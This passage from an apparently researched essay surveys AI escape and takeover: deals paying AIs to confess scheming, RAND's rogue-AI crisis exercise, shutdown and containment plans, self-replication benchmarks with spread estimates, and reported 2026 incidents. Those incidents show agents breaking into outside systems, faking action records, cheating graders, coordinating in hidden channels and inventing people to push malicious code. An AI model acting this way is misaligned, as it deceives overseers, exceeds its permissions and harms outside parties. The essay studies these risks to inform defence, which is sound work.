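Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic, have made a real offer to a model, Claude 3 Opus. According to the publication Transformer, they gave it a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether it would then stop lying to the experimenters. In some versions they also promised to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But promising money had no more effect than offering to take Claude's objections directly to Fish.

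This shows that a model can respond to an offer, and the researchers made a promise that others could see them keep. However, Claude was objecting to particular tasks and was not being asked to give up a takeover attempt. Pan adds that a model might have kept hiding its objections if it suspected a test and expected to be retrained for confessing.

### Objections to paying AIs

Current models may not have goals stable enough to bargain over. A model can accept an offer in one conversation and behave differently in the next. A model that has read about such deals might also claim to be a schemer when it isn't. Redwood's post suggests training the model on documents about the agreement, so that its other copies know what it promised.

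Pan replies that stability matters more for some deals than for others. An AI can provide evidence of its misalignment in a single conversation, as long as people can check that evidence, but its promise not to take over is worth little unless nearly every copy keeps it for a long time. The objection is therefore a serious problem for the most ambitious deals but much less of one for small experiments.

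Paying for confessions could also encourage AIs to misbehave. Transformer points out that if a company offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A reader of the Forethought proposal compared this to workers joining a communist party to be paid for leaving it.

In the same discussion, one commenter proposed paying the AI first and watching what it does with the money. By analogy, an employer could test an employee who claims to care only about the company by giving them $10 million with no conditions. If the employee spends it on anything other than the company, the claim was false. Paying first removes the reward for confessing, but a scheming AI that suspected a test could donate the money to a respectable charity and reveal nothing.

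One reader of Pan's essay objected that a technology company has no authority to negotiate for its country or for humanity, and that a government that took AI risk seriously would strongly disapprove of such talks. Pan agreed about the lack of authority and would welcome governments taking over the negotiations. A company can offer its own money without anyone's permission, but it can't offer a share of outer space. If AIs have wants that matter morally and would cost very little to satisfy, it may also be wrong to satisfy them only if the AIs confess.

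Others worry that payments would strengthen a misaligned AI. Thornley and MacAskill compare paying a risk-averse AI to a dictator giving expensive wine to generals, who already command troops and can't use the wine to stage a coup. The comparison works for a payment of 10 cents a day, but giving a large amount of compute to an AI that values resources linearly would make it more able to take over.

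A confession would also have to change what people did. The leaders in the CoCo story have already dismissed calls to slow down, and they could dismiss CoCo-Q's evidence as another odd chatbot output. In a rough calculation, Finnveden gave a one-in-three chance that such confessions would be substantially compelling. He estimated that a leading company could lower the risk of takeover by about 0.14 percentage points, from around 20 per cent, by promising 10 per cent of its equity to AIs. He warned against taking the figures at face value, but thought the result large enough to justify more work.

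## How governments respond in exercises and plans

If a company never offered its AI a deal, or the AI refused one and escaped, governments would have to respond, possibly before they knew that an AI was involved. In 2025 RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran an exercise that put players in this position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, called Robot Insurgency.

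### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the US president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator chaired the discussion as National Security Advisor. They had to assess a near-future crisis and recommend what the president should do. Fifty people took part, with 11 to 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, 11 of whom made up the entire fourth group. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

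In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, the government has traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

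In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

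The speed of the crisis makes this worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that China and a rogue AI are the only suspects, and that the right response is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Waiting for better evidence is worth 6, because the advisers could still choose correctly later, after some further damage. They should act at once only if they are more than 60 per cent sure who is responsible. But if the damage spreads so fast that waiting is worth only 4, they should act on their best guess even if the odds are 50-50. At those odds, half of the guesses would be wrong, and the United States would then either confront a country that had done nothing or seek help from the one that had attacked it.

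An escaped AI that understood this would have good reason to hide its part in an attack, or to make the attack look like a government's. The two countries best placed to contain the AI would then be preparing to fight each other. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs gain power similarly, by warning each government about the other's weapons.

Even if the attack could be traced to an AI, the players also wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. In Ånestrand's scenario, states launch a fifth of the first 100,000 rogue AIs to carry out operations that nobody can trace to them. A US president who learned that an AI was responsible might still suspect that China had released it, and the Chinese government might suspect the Americans. Players in all four runs wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis.

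### Acting before anyone knows who did it

The players also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The players doubted that the government could do much of this at short notice. They had no detailed list of which infrastructure was most at risk or how to take it offline safely. A shutdown would depend on the companies that make and run the machines, many of which come from abroad. Some players thought off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since an attacker could take over a software switch. One group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system, so the government would need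 another way to reach companies and allies.

In the two runs that discussed the public's role, players couldn't agree on what to ask people to do. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

By the second turn, many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. That judgement depends on the script, in which the AI goes from an unexplained attack to worldwide spread in a week, whatever the players recommend. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know and have ready than of whether they could respond effectively. All four groups raised the problem of attribution, including the one made up entirely of officials, so the concern was not limited to analysts.

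### Contacting a silent AI

The players considered contacting the AI. Smith and colleagues list its intentions, and how to communicate with it, among the seven main issues that came up. The agents never sent a message, so the players had to guess what the agents wanted. The players said they would need to understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology better before they could communicate with it.

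The discussion seems to have gone no further towards negotiation. Players asked for plans covering diplomacy with other countries and rules for fighting a new kind of opponent, but not what to offer an AI or who should speak to it. In all four runs, players wanted a way to counterattack.

This isn't surprising, because the players had almost nothing to bargain with. They didn't know what the agents valued, so they couldn't make an attractive offer. They also had no reliable way to hurt the agents, and no reason to think that one agent could make promises for the others. In Veld's story, Agent-4 removes some of these difficulties by writing first and saying what it wants. RAND made its agents silent, so the exercise can't show how the same players would have reacted to a call like ALICE's.

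### Three last resorts

The players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Michael Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercise, examined three of the more drastic options in a separate paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). These measures might work worldwide, and the United States could in theory carry them out alone at short notice.

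He assumed an extreme case, in which the AI is spreading around the world, threatens humanity and can survive without people to maintain its machines. For most of its story, Sable would not fit this description, because it needs power-station crews and chip factories. Governments would have less destructive options against an AI that still depends on people.

The least destructive of Vermeer's three measures is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue's copies and delete them. The hunters could have more computing power than the rogue, because they could be given whole data centres while it has to find its own hardware.

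Neither hunter programs nor digital vermin exist, and either could get out of control. A hunter program might need as much independence as its target to keep up, and restrictions that kept it obedient might also make it lose. Digital vermin could carry an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it first. Vermeer still thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures.

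A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and its copies from working together. The United States could try to disrupt the systems that route traffic or look up website addresses, or it could disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables. But engineers built the internet to survive the loss of many parts, and much of the equipment is in other countries. A capable AI might also find its own routes through what remained. Banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces all rely on the internet, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without internet access.

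The third measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding nuclear weapons far above the ground. It might destroy electronics and power grids that the AI depends on. Covering the world would probably take hundreds of explosions. Nobody could know the effect in advance, because ordinary buildings provide some shielding and large data centres may provide more. The explosions would look like the start of a nuclear attack, and other nuclear powers might respond in kind.

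Even if no country retaliated, the pulse would have to damage the AI more than it damaged people's ability to keep fighting. An AI with shielded robots and stored backups could recover while humans had no electricity. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting the power to particular data centres would be better when the authorities know where the AI is.

None of the three measures looks reliable, partly because Vermeer chose measures that one country could take alone, worldwide and without warning, and such measures are likely to be crude. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could shut down data centres on its own territory, with much less damage. Vermeer makes a similar point about planning. He also thinks that deterring or persuading a rogue AI would probably be an important part of any strategy, although his paper doesn't examine either.

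### Gruetzemacher's scheme for responding

Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework matches the response to the severity of the incident, using the two cases in the definition of loss of control. If regaining control is extremely costly, governments need a plan for doing so. If it is impossible, the only useful work is to make such an incident less likely beforehand.

Gruetzemacher would do this by turning impossible cases into extremely costly ones. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from a system under human control. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that can't be overridden through a computer network. These measures rely on the limits of computation, information theory and physics, which Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* would constrain even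 a superintelligence.

An AI that couldn't break such a lock could still try to persuade or bribe the people who hold the key. Gruetzemacher sees forcing the AI to rely on persuasion as progress, because persuasion may fail and people may notice it. In the race ending of AI 2027, however, persuasion is Agent-5's greatest strength, and officials who trusted it might remove the locks to save money.

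For cases in which people can still regain control, the framework has three classes of response.

| Class | What the authorities restrict | Likely harm from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Mostly local |
| 1 | Networks, groups of data centres and robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Power and industrial production | Loss of food, water and medical care, perhaps for billions of people |

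A government should move up to the next class of response when the incident threatens to do more damage than that response would. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting, it keeps each step in place until it has confirmed that the threat is over. The highest class requires extremely high confidence that the danger is real, which may be hard to get in time. In RAND's exercise, the players went a week of scenario time without knowing who had attacked them.

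The right class of response also depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in the world's infrastructure. A very capable AI that has only just escaped may still depend on a few machines that the authorities can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this short period the self-exfiltration window. On Clippy's first night, for example, its only outside copy sits on one badly secured server. A large population of weaker copies, like the one in Ånestrand's scenario, is hard to remove because it is so widespread, although no single copy is very dangerous. The worst case is an AI that is both highly capable and deeply embedded.

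Containment comes before neutralisation because it limits the damage while people search for the remaining copies. The search could be very difficult. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the AI once governments relax. He thinks a hunter/killer AI would be more useful during neutralisation than during containment, since it can't immediately cut off an AI's power or hardware. The surest alternative is to replace the affected equipment or leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, though a country that has lost its networks will want to restore them.

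The framework includes little on how countries would coordinate. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this as a major limitation, since a widely distributed AI would probably be running in many countries.

### How containment changes what an AI can demand

Gruetzemacher expects good preparation to deter AIs as well as stop them. An AI planning a takeover has to consider whether people would shut down the systems it needs, and it may doubt that they would if a shutdown would also kill many people. Preparing society to survive a shutdown makes the threat more believable.

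The threat of a shutdown lowers the AI's outside option, which is what it can expect without a deal. Suppose the future is worth 100, and an escaped AI has a 40 per cent chance of taking over if the power and networks stay on, but only 20 per cent if people shut them down. A shutdown is then worth 20 to humans, before counting its harm. If it would do 30 worth of harm through hunger and failing hospitals, leaders should decide against it. An AI that knows this will ignore the threat, and its outside option stays at 40.

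Now suppose that food reserves and backup power reduce the harm from a shutdown to 10. Leaders would gain more than they lost by going ahead with it, so the threat is credible and the AI's outside option falls to 20. Without a deal, humans can expect 70, which is 100 minus the AI's 20 and the 10 lost in the shutdown. Both sides would therefore prefer a settlement that gave the AI between 20 and 30. Before the preparations, the AI would have held out for 40. The preparations weaken its bargaining position by making a shutdown less harmful, without improving the method of shutting it down.

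An electromagnetic pulse makes a poor threat because it would harm people so much that an AI might reasonably expect them never to use it. A threat the AI doesn't believe won't change what it expects to get without a deal.

Making a takeover less likely to succeed may not be enough to prevent an attack. If the AI expects its developer to delete it, it gains nothing by obeying, and even a 20 per cent chance of takeover is better. Gruetzemacher accepts that systems facing replacement might take large risks. A government could combine the threat with an offer like those Redwood Research and Forethought propose, and the offer could be smaller once a takeover was less likely to succeed.

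Preparing also takes time, and an AI that saw its chances falling from 40 to 20 per cent would have reason to attack before governments finished. Fearon's model predicts such an attack by a side that is losing power. Governments might reduce the danger by preparing while AIs are still weak. They might also keep the details of the shutdown secret, although the plan would not deter an AI that knew nothing about it. They could disclose the food reserves and backup power, since knowing about them would help the AI very little.

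### What players learn by facing an AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, a person plays the AI, whereas RAND's exercise uses a script to determine what it does. Steven Adler describes playing the AI in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. There were about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everybody working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and Adler's AI grew more capable over the game. A dice roll determined its values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival above what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

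Governments behave differently from game to game. Sometimes they are so inattentive that the leading company ends up with the power, and in some games China invades Taiwan. The AI Futures Project starts its games at the April 2027 point in its story, partly because it expects major governments to consider extreme measures only after that.

One game in Washington tested a worldwide shutdown, as a participant recounts in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The AI rebelled so openly that the players had all the warning they could have hoped for. They agreed to unplug every AI server in the world, but this took a few months. By then a very intelligent copy was hiding on a few computers, and the players had switched off every AI that might have been able to fight it. At the end, most of them agreed that the hidden AI would eventually win.

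The players had contained the AI without neutralising it, the mistake Gruetzemacher warns against. Veld's treaty avoids part of the problem by leaving about a tenth of the world's AI compute running, with Elara-3 available to help. But the players reached their verdict by discussion and didn't play out the rest of the story. An AI on a few computers would have had very little compute, and with the data centres off it could not simply have taken over more. How long it would need to recover depends on how much a superintelligence can do with so little hardware, and players can't determine that from a game.

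Human players also have trouble representing such an AI. Adler thought his own plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, so a game in which the humans win may only show that they outwitted another person. Players can instead overestimate a superintelligence by assuming that it would find some way to win.

An exercise can still reproduce the ignorance that a written story usually loses. A story's writer knows from the start which AI is misaligned and who launched an attack, and can easily let the characters work it out in time. In Veld's story, Elara-3 correctly tells the White House that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of the crisis, and the president listens. RAND's players had to give advice without such help, and they found that their best options ruled each other out. Organisers can also repeat an exercise with one condition changed. Smith and colleagues suggest giving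 future players a way to identify the attacker quickly, which would show whether better information leads to different advice.

AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to run exercises of their own (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). Axios reported in October 2026 that the companies think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and that they expect one within 6 to 12 months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years: experts describe a catastrophe as inevitable and assume that the public will panic, and the news media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat.

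The objection applies to treating RAND's attack scenario as a prediction. It applies less to the preparations the players asked for, because backup systems, secure communications and a quick way to identify an attacker would be just as useful if the attacker turned out to be a human government.

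## What tests and incidents show about escape and copying

The players in RAND's exercise faced AI agents that had already spread around the world. Since at least 2023, researchers have been measuring how close real models are to spreading like that. In 2026, several models broke into outside computer systems without anyone telling them to.

### RepliBench in 2025

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests for self-replication. AISI's *RepliBench* divides the task into four abilities:

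- obtaining the model's own weights
- starting copies on new machines
- getting the money or compute to run them
- keeping them running without humans regaining control.

AISI counted how often a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best model succeeded at least once more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 of 20 on the hardest versions. A model with a 7 per cent chance on each try would succeed at least once in ten about half the time. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because an AI trying to get its weights past its developer's defences might be caught the first time it failed.

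The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and some persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures may not have reflected a lack of ability, because a few models reported finishing tasks they had never started, and others refused to continue once they detected they were in a simulation.

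Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built RepliBench, concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The benchmark is better suited to showing that a model can't replicate than that it can, because a model that fails a necessary step can't complete the process, but one that passes every step separately may still fail to combine them.

### Palisade's break-in tests

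A year later the American group Palisade Research tried the steps in sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a target computer, install an AI model on it and start it. The researchers had planted one simple weakness in each target and left out the defences that a real company would normally have. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

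In Palisade's tests, only the Qwen models copied their own weights. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download its weights. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) explains that Palisade had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen because their own weights aren't public.

| Model | Released | What it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
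|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

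Opus 4.6 had only 36 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent. Refusals make a large difference for GPT-5.4, which declined 46 of its 82 runs. They offer less protection with an open model such as Qwen, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but usually failed to transfer Qwen's weights or get the copy working. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time, and improved mainly at installing a large AI on an unfamiliar machine. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months therefore does not show a similar improvement at breaking in, and the 81 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often Opus 4.6 could get into a well-defended computer.

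Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the copying continued from there to Finland and then India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 50 minutes each. The researchers stopped the test there, although the last copy was working and could have continued. The larger Qwen model did less well in a separate series of tests, succeeding in 9 per cent of its second hops and 6 per cent of its third hops.

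In some successful runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from a public website instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Copying an open model doesn't require exfiltration, because its weights are already public. The Palisade results are therefore most relevant to the opening of Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline, in which people take a published model and tell it to replicate. The results are much less informative about how an AI like Agent-4 would get its weights out of a company that was guarding them.

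### Palisade's spread simulator

Palisade also built a public simulator of how fast such copies could spread. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the success rates and times from the tests and assumes that targets are unlimited and every copy keeps making more copies.

The underlying arithmetic is simple. Suppose that every copy makes one attempt per hop and a share *s* of attempts succeed. The number of copies then grows on average by a factor of 1 + *s* with each hop, so after *n* hops one copy has become

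(1 + *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At 50 minutes per hop, there are 14.4 hops in 12 hours.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 21,600 |
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | About 5,100 |
| 33% (GPT-5.4) | About 61 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that vulnerable machines never run out and that nobody removes a copy.

Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. According to The Decoder, the simulator produced 13,000 copies for Opus in 12 hours, more than twice the number in the table. The average time of 50 minutes per hop comes from Qwen's run, and shortening each hop to about 45 minutes would be enough to explain the difference.

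Both figures for Opus also assume that every copy can hack as well as Opus 4.6, but the copies in the tests were Qwen. If a single Opus agent kept breaking into machines with an 81 per cent success rate, and each Qwen copy it installed succeeded 19 per cent of the time, there would be about 48 copies of Qwen after 12 hours and no new copies of Opus.

Air and colleagues expect the shortage of suitable targets to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The agent would have to find badly secured machines with powerful AI chips, and few servers on the open internet have such chips. If only one attempt in a hundred reached such a machine, Opus's success rate per hop would fall to 0.81 per cent. One copy would then become an average of 1.12 copies in 12 hours, and the population would take three days to double.

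The rate at which defenders must remove copies changes just as much. At the full 81 per cent, they would have to remove 45 per cent of the copies every 50 minutes to stop the population from growing. If suitable machines were that rare, removing about a fifth of the copies each day would be enough.

### Outside criticism of the Palisade study

Several outside experts thought the study's wording made a familiar kind of attack sound newer than it was. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive at a consultancy, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the agents had carried out a series of fairly standard break-ins. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who builds AI systems, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Worms, which are programs that spread themselves from computer to computer, have existed for decades.

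Watkins also pointed out that a large model is much harder to move than an ordinary worm, and that the transfer would probably attract attention on a monitored network. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. The eight terabytes that Sable steals in Yudkowsky and Soares's story would be 67 times as much. Palisade's agents took between 30 and 60 minutes for each replication. Even if copying took the full hour, moving Sable's eight terabytes at the same speed would take less than three days. Watkins did not think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could feasibly replicate itself at present.

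Air and colleagues note that large models are routinely moved between data centres with AI chips, the places an escaping AI would most want to reach, so the traffic from one more transfer might not stand out. They also cite a finding that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. But an AI that had to spread through data centres would have far fewer targets than a worm that can run on any office computer.

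An AI could rent its hardware instead of stealing it. The smaller Qwen models run on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent. Palisade did not test whether the models could earn that much. Most of Ånestrand's rogue AIs survive by renting hardware with money they earn.

Watkins was more concerned about criminals using AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks. Air and colleagues also consider people who deliberately release such agents, and they think an AI acting on its own initiative would face extra barriers. If its weights weren't public, it would have to steal or recreate them, and it would probably need much more hardware.

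### Whether a model would try

Palisade told its models to replicate, so the study measured their ability to do so rather than their motives. Most of the evidence about motive comes from artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group. Another study cited by Air and colleagues found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that a new model would replace them.

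This fits Omohundro's prediction that an AI will resist having its goals changed. But in each experiment the researchers supplied the threat. AISI's tests found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, even as models' scores on self-replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small groups of agents that ran without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to remove.

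Companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards but no longer lists it as one, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that can't delay a release.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit flaws in software, with some of their safeguards turned off. It had not given them internet access.

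OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, which were each supposed to work alone, communicated through a shared software store. One left a note there for others on 12 May, during an earlier training run. By June the agents had used the store as a message board and reached the internet through it. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July without realising how important the board was, and the agents soon set up another. On 10 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, and by 19 July they also had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security team noticed something unusual that day.

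The agents divided the work and traded expertise for help. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some called themselves a "swarm", but agents also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. One agent hesitated to act without permission, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

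The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they had read that a grader might also check how they found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to learn how to get past the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make this check, so the continued attacks didn't help them pass.

These agents were misaligned, because OpenAI did not want them to do any of this. But unlike Agent-4, which is adversarially misaligned, they showed no sign of having long-term goals of their own. Their behaviour is closer to that of Gwern's Clippy, which also begins as a model trying to get a high reward, but Clippy copies its weights to an outside server on the first night. The OpenAI agents took over some outside accounts and ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI did not report in either of its write-ups that they moved their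 weights there.

OpenAI deactivated the model mainly responsible, encrypted its weights and restricted access to them. Shutting down the original would not have been enough if a copy had been running elsewhere. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot" and held back its largest planned training run while it improved its safeguards.

### The Claude incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it added in September. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

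In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models didn't have to break out of anything. They differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
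- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** broke into an outside company, realised that the target was real and stopped.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but changed its view after investigating further. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model noted more often that it might do harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

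Mythos 5 also needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried several ways of paying for one, but they all failed, and it eventually found a free email service that didn't require a number. The model needed money for one small step in a test and wasn't trying to support itself. Still, it struggled to get enough to pay for a phone number, whereas Clippy easily steals several hundred million dollars.

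AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more deceptive case. AISI had deliberately given its test agents internet access, so none of them escaped from their test environment. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

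The agents in AISI's tests were also trying to solve the exercise they were given. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which fits an AI that fulfills a request by means its owner would never have approved. Some of AISI's tasks had wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, but Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when a permitted solution did exist.

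Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

### Did any of them copy themselves, hide or bargain?

| Incident | Copied its own weights out | Hid what it was doing | Sought a deal with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | None reported | Some agents falsified records of their actions | None reported |
| Anthropic's four incidents | None reported | None found | None reported |
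| AISI's tests | None reported | Mythos 5 used false identities and disguised its earlier activity | None reported |

None of these incidents was an escape by the definition used here. The models' actions reached external computers, but as far as the reports show, the models kept running on machines that their developers or testers had chosen. Anthropic said of its first three incidents that Claude didn't exfiltrate itself.

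Hiding was more common. METR and Redwood Research found that about 7 per cent of the OpenAI transcripts they studied contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader, but this could also mislead a human reading the record. In AISI's tests, after someone publicly challenged Mythos 5, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its incidents, but it did find that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

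U3 and Sable hide so that they can pursue plans lasting months or years, whereas the real models hid things to get through a test. The skills overlap, though, and a developer reading falsified records would have trouble telling which aim was behind them.

None of the reports describes a model making demands or offering humans a deal. The OpenAI agents bargained with one another, and one proposed emailing the owner of some data to ask for access, but other agents rejected the idea as manipulative. Mythos 5 wrote to real people during AISI's tests, but it was trying to trick them into running harmful code. A model whose only goal is to finish a test has little reason to negotiate, because that goal ends with the test. In all the scenarios where AIs bargain with governments, the AIs have goals that extend far into the future.

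### Predicted dates and the record

Some scenarios put dates on their escapes, and several of those dates have now passed.

| Scenario | Event | Date in the story | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE | A developer announces that its AI has escaped into several data centres | December 2024 | No such announcement |
| U3 | An AI that has escaped unnoticed releases pathogens in 30 cities | June 2026 | No such attack |
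| Rogue Replication Timeline | An AI can copy itself between servers without human help | Early 2026 | Palisade showed this in May 2026, on easy targets |
| Rogue Replication Timeline | A large population of rogue AIs is spreading | November 2026 | No sign of one |
| AI 2027 | Tests suggest that Agent-2 might survive outside its company | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Veld's sequel | Agent-4 copies itself to outside machines and publishes its weights | Autumn 2027 | Not yet due |

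Mukobi and Clymer described escapes that would have needed much faster progress than occurred. Ånestrand was nearly right about when an AI would be able to copy itself from machine to machine. The wave he expected to follow has not appeared, although the Qwen models are public and anyone could tell one to replicate. Open models may still lack the abilities that Ånestrand's rogue AIs have, because breaking into machines with planted weaknesses is much easier than finding real ones or paying for servers month after month.

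AI 2027's prediction about Agent-2 covers hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. Palisade has shown the first two in simple conditions. The OpenAI agents went unrecognised for weeks, but OpenAI was paying for their compute and had not switched on its monitoring for those tests. Agent-2 would not have that advantage after an escape.

The real incidents also came about differently from most of the fictional ones. In the stories, a single highly capable AI usually plans and acts in secret. OpenAI's agents found one another's notes by chance, disagreed about what was acceptable and generated so much activity that they crashed the software store they were using. They had already learned to cooperate against their developer's restrictions, but nobody had built or trained an AI that schemed in secret.

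A covert escape might not appear in the public record. At OpenAI, the alert that exposed the agents came 68 days after their first message, although one of the company's teams had seen some of the activity in May. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, and two of the three organisations in its July report had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. An escape in the autumn of 2026 could therefore still be undiscovered in December. A hundred thousand rogue AIs would be much harder to miss, because each would need a powerful computer and electricity that somebody was paying for.

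## Which assumptions decide how a scenario ends

In 2026 real models broke into other people's computers and hid some of what they did, but no reported incident went far enough to show how an escape would end. The scenarios' endings therefore come from their premises. The table compares seven premises across the written scenarios and the exercise that RAND ran four times from the same script. A dash means the premise plays no clear part in the plot.

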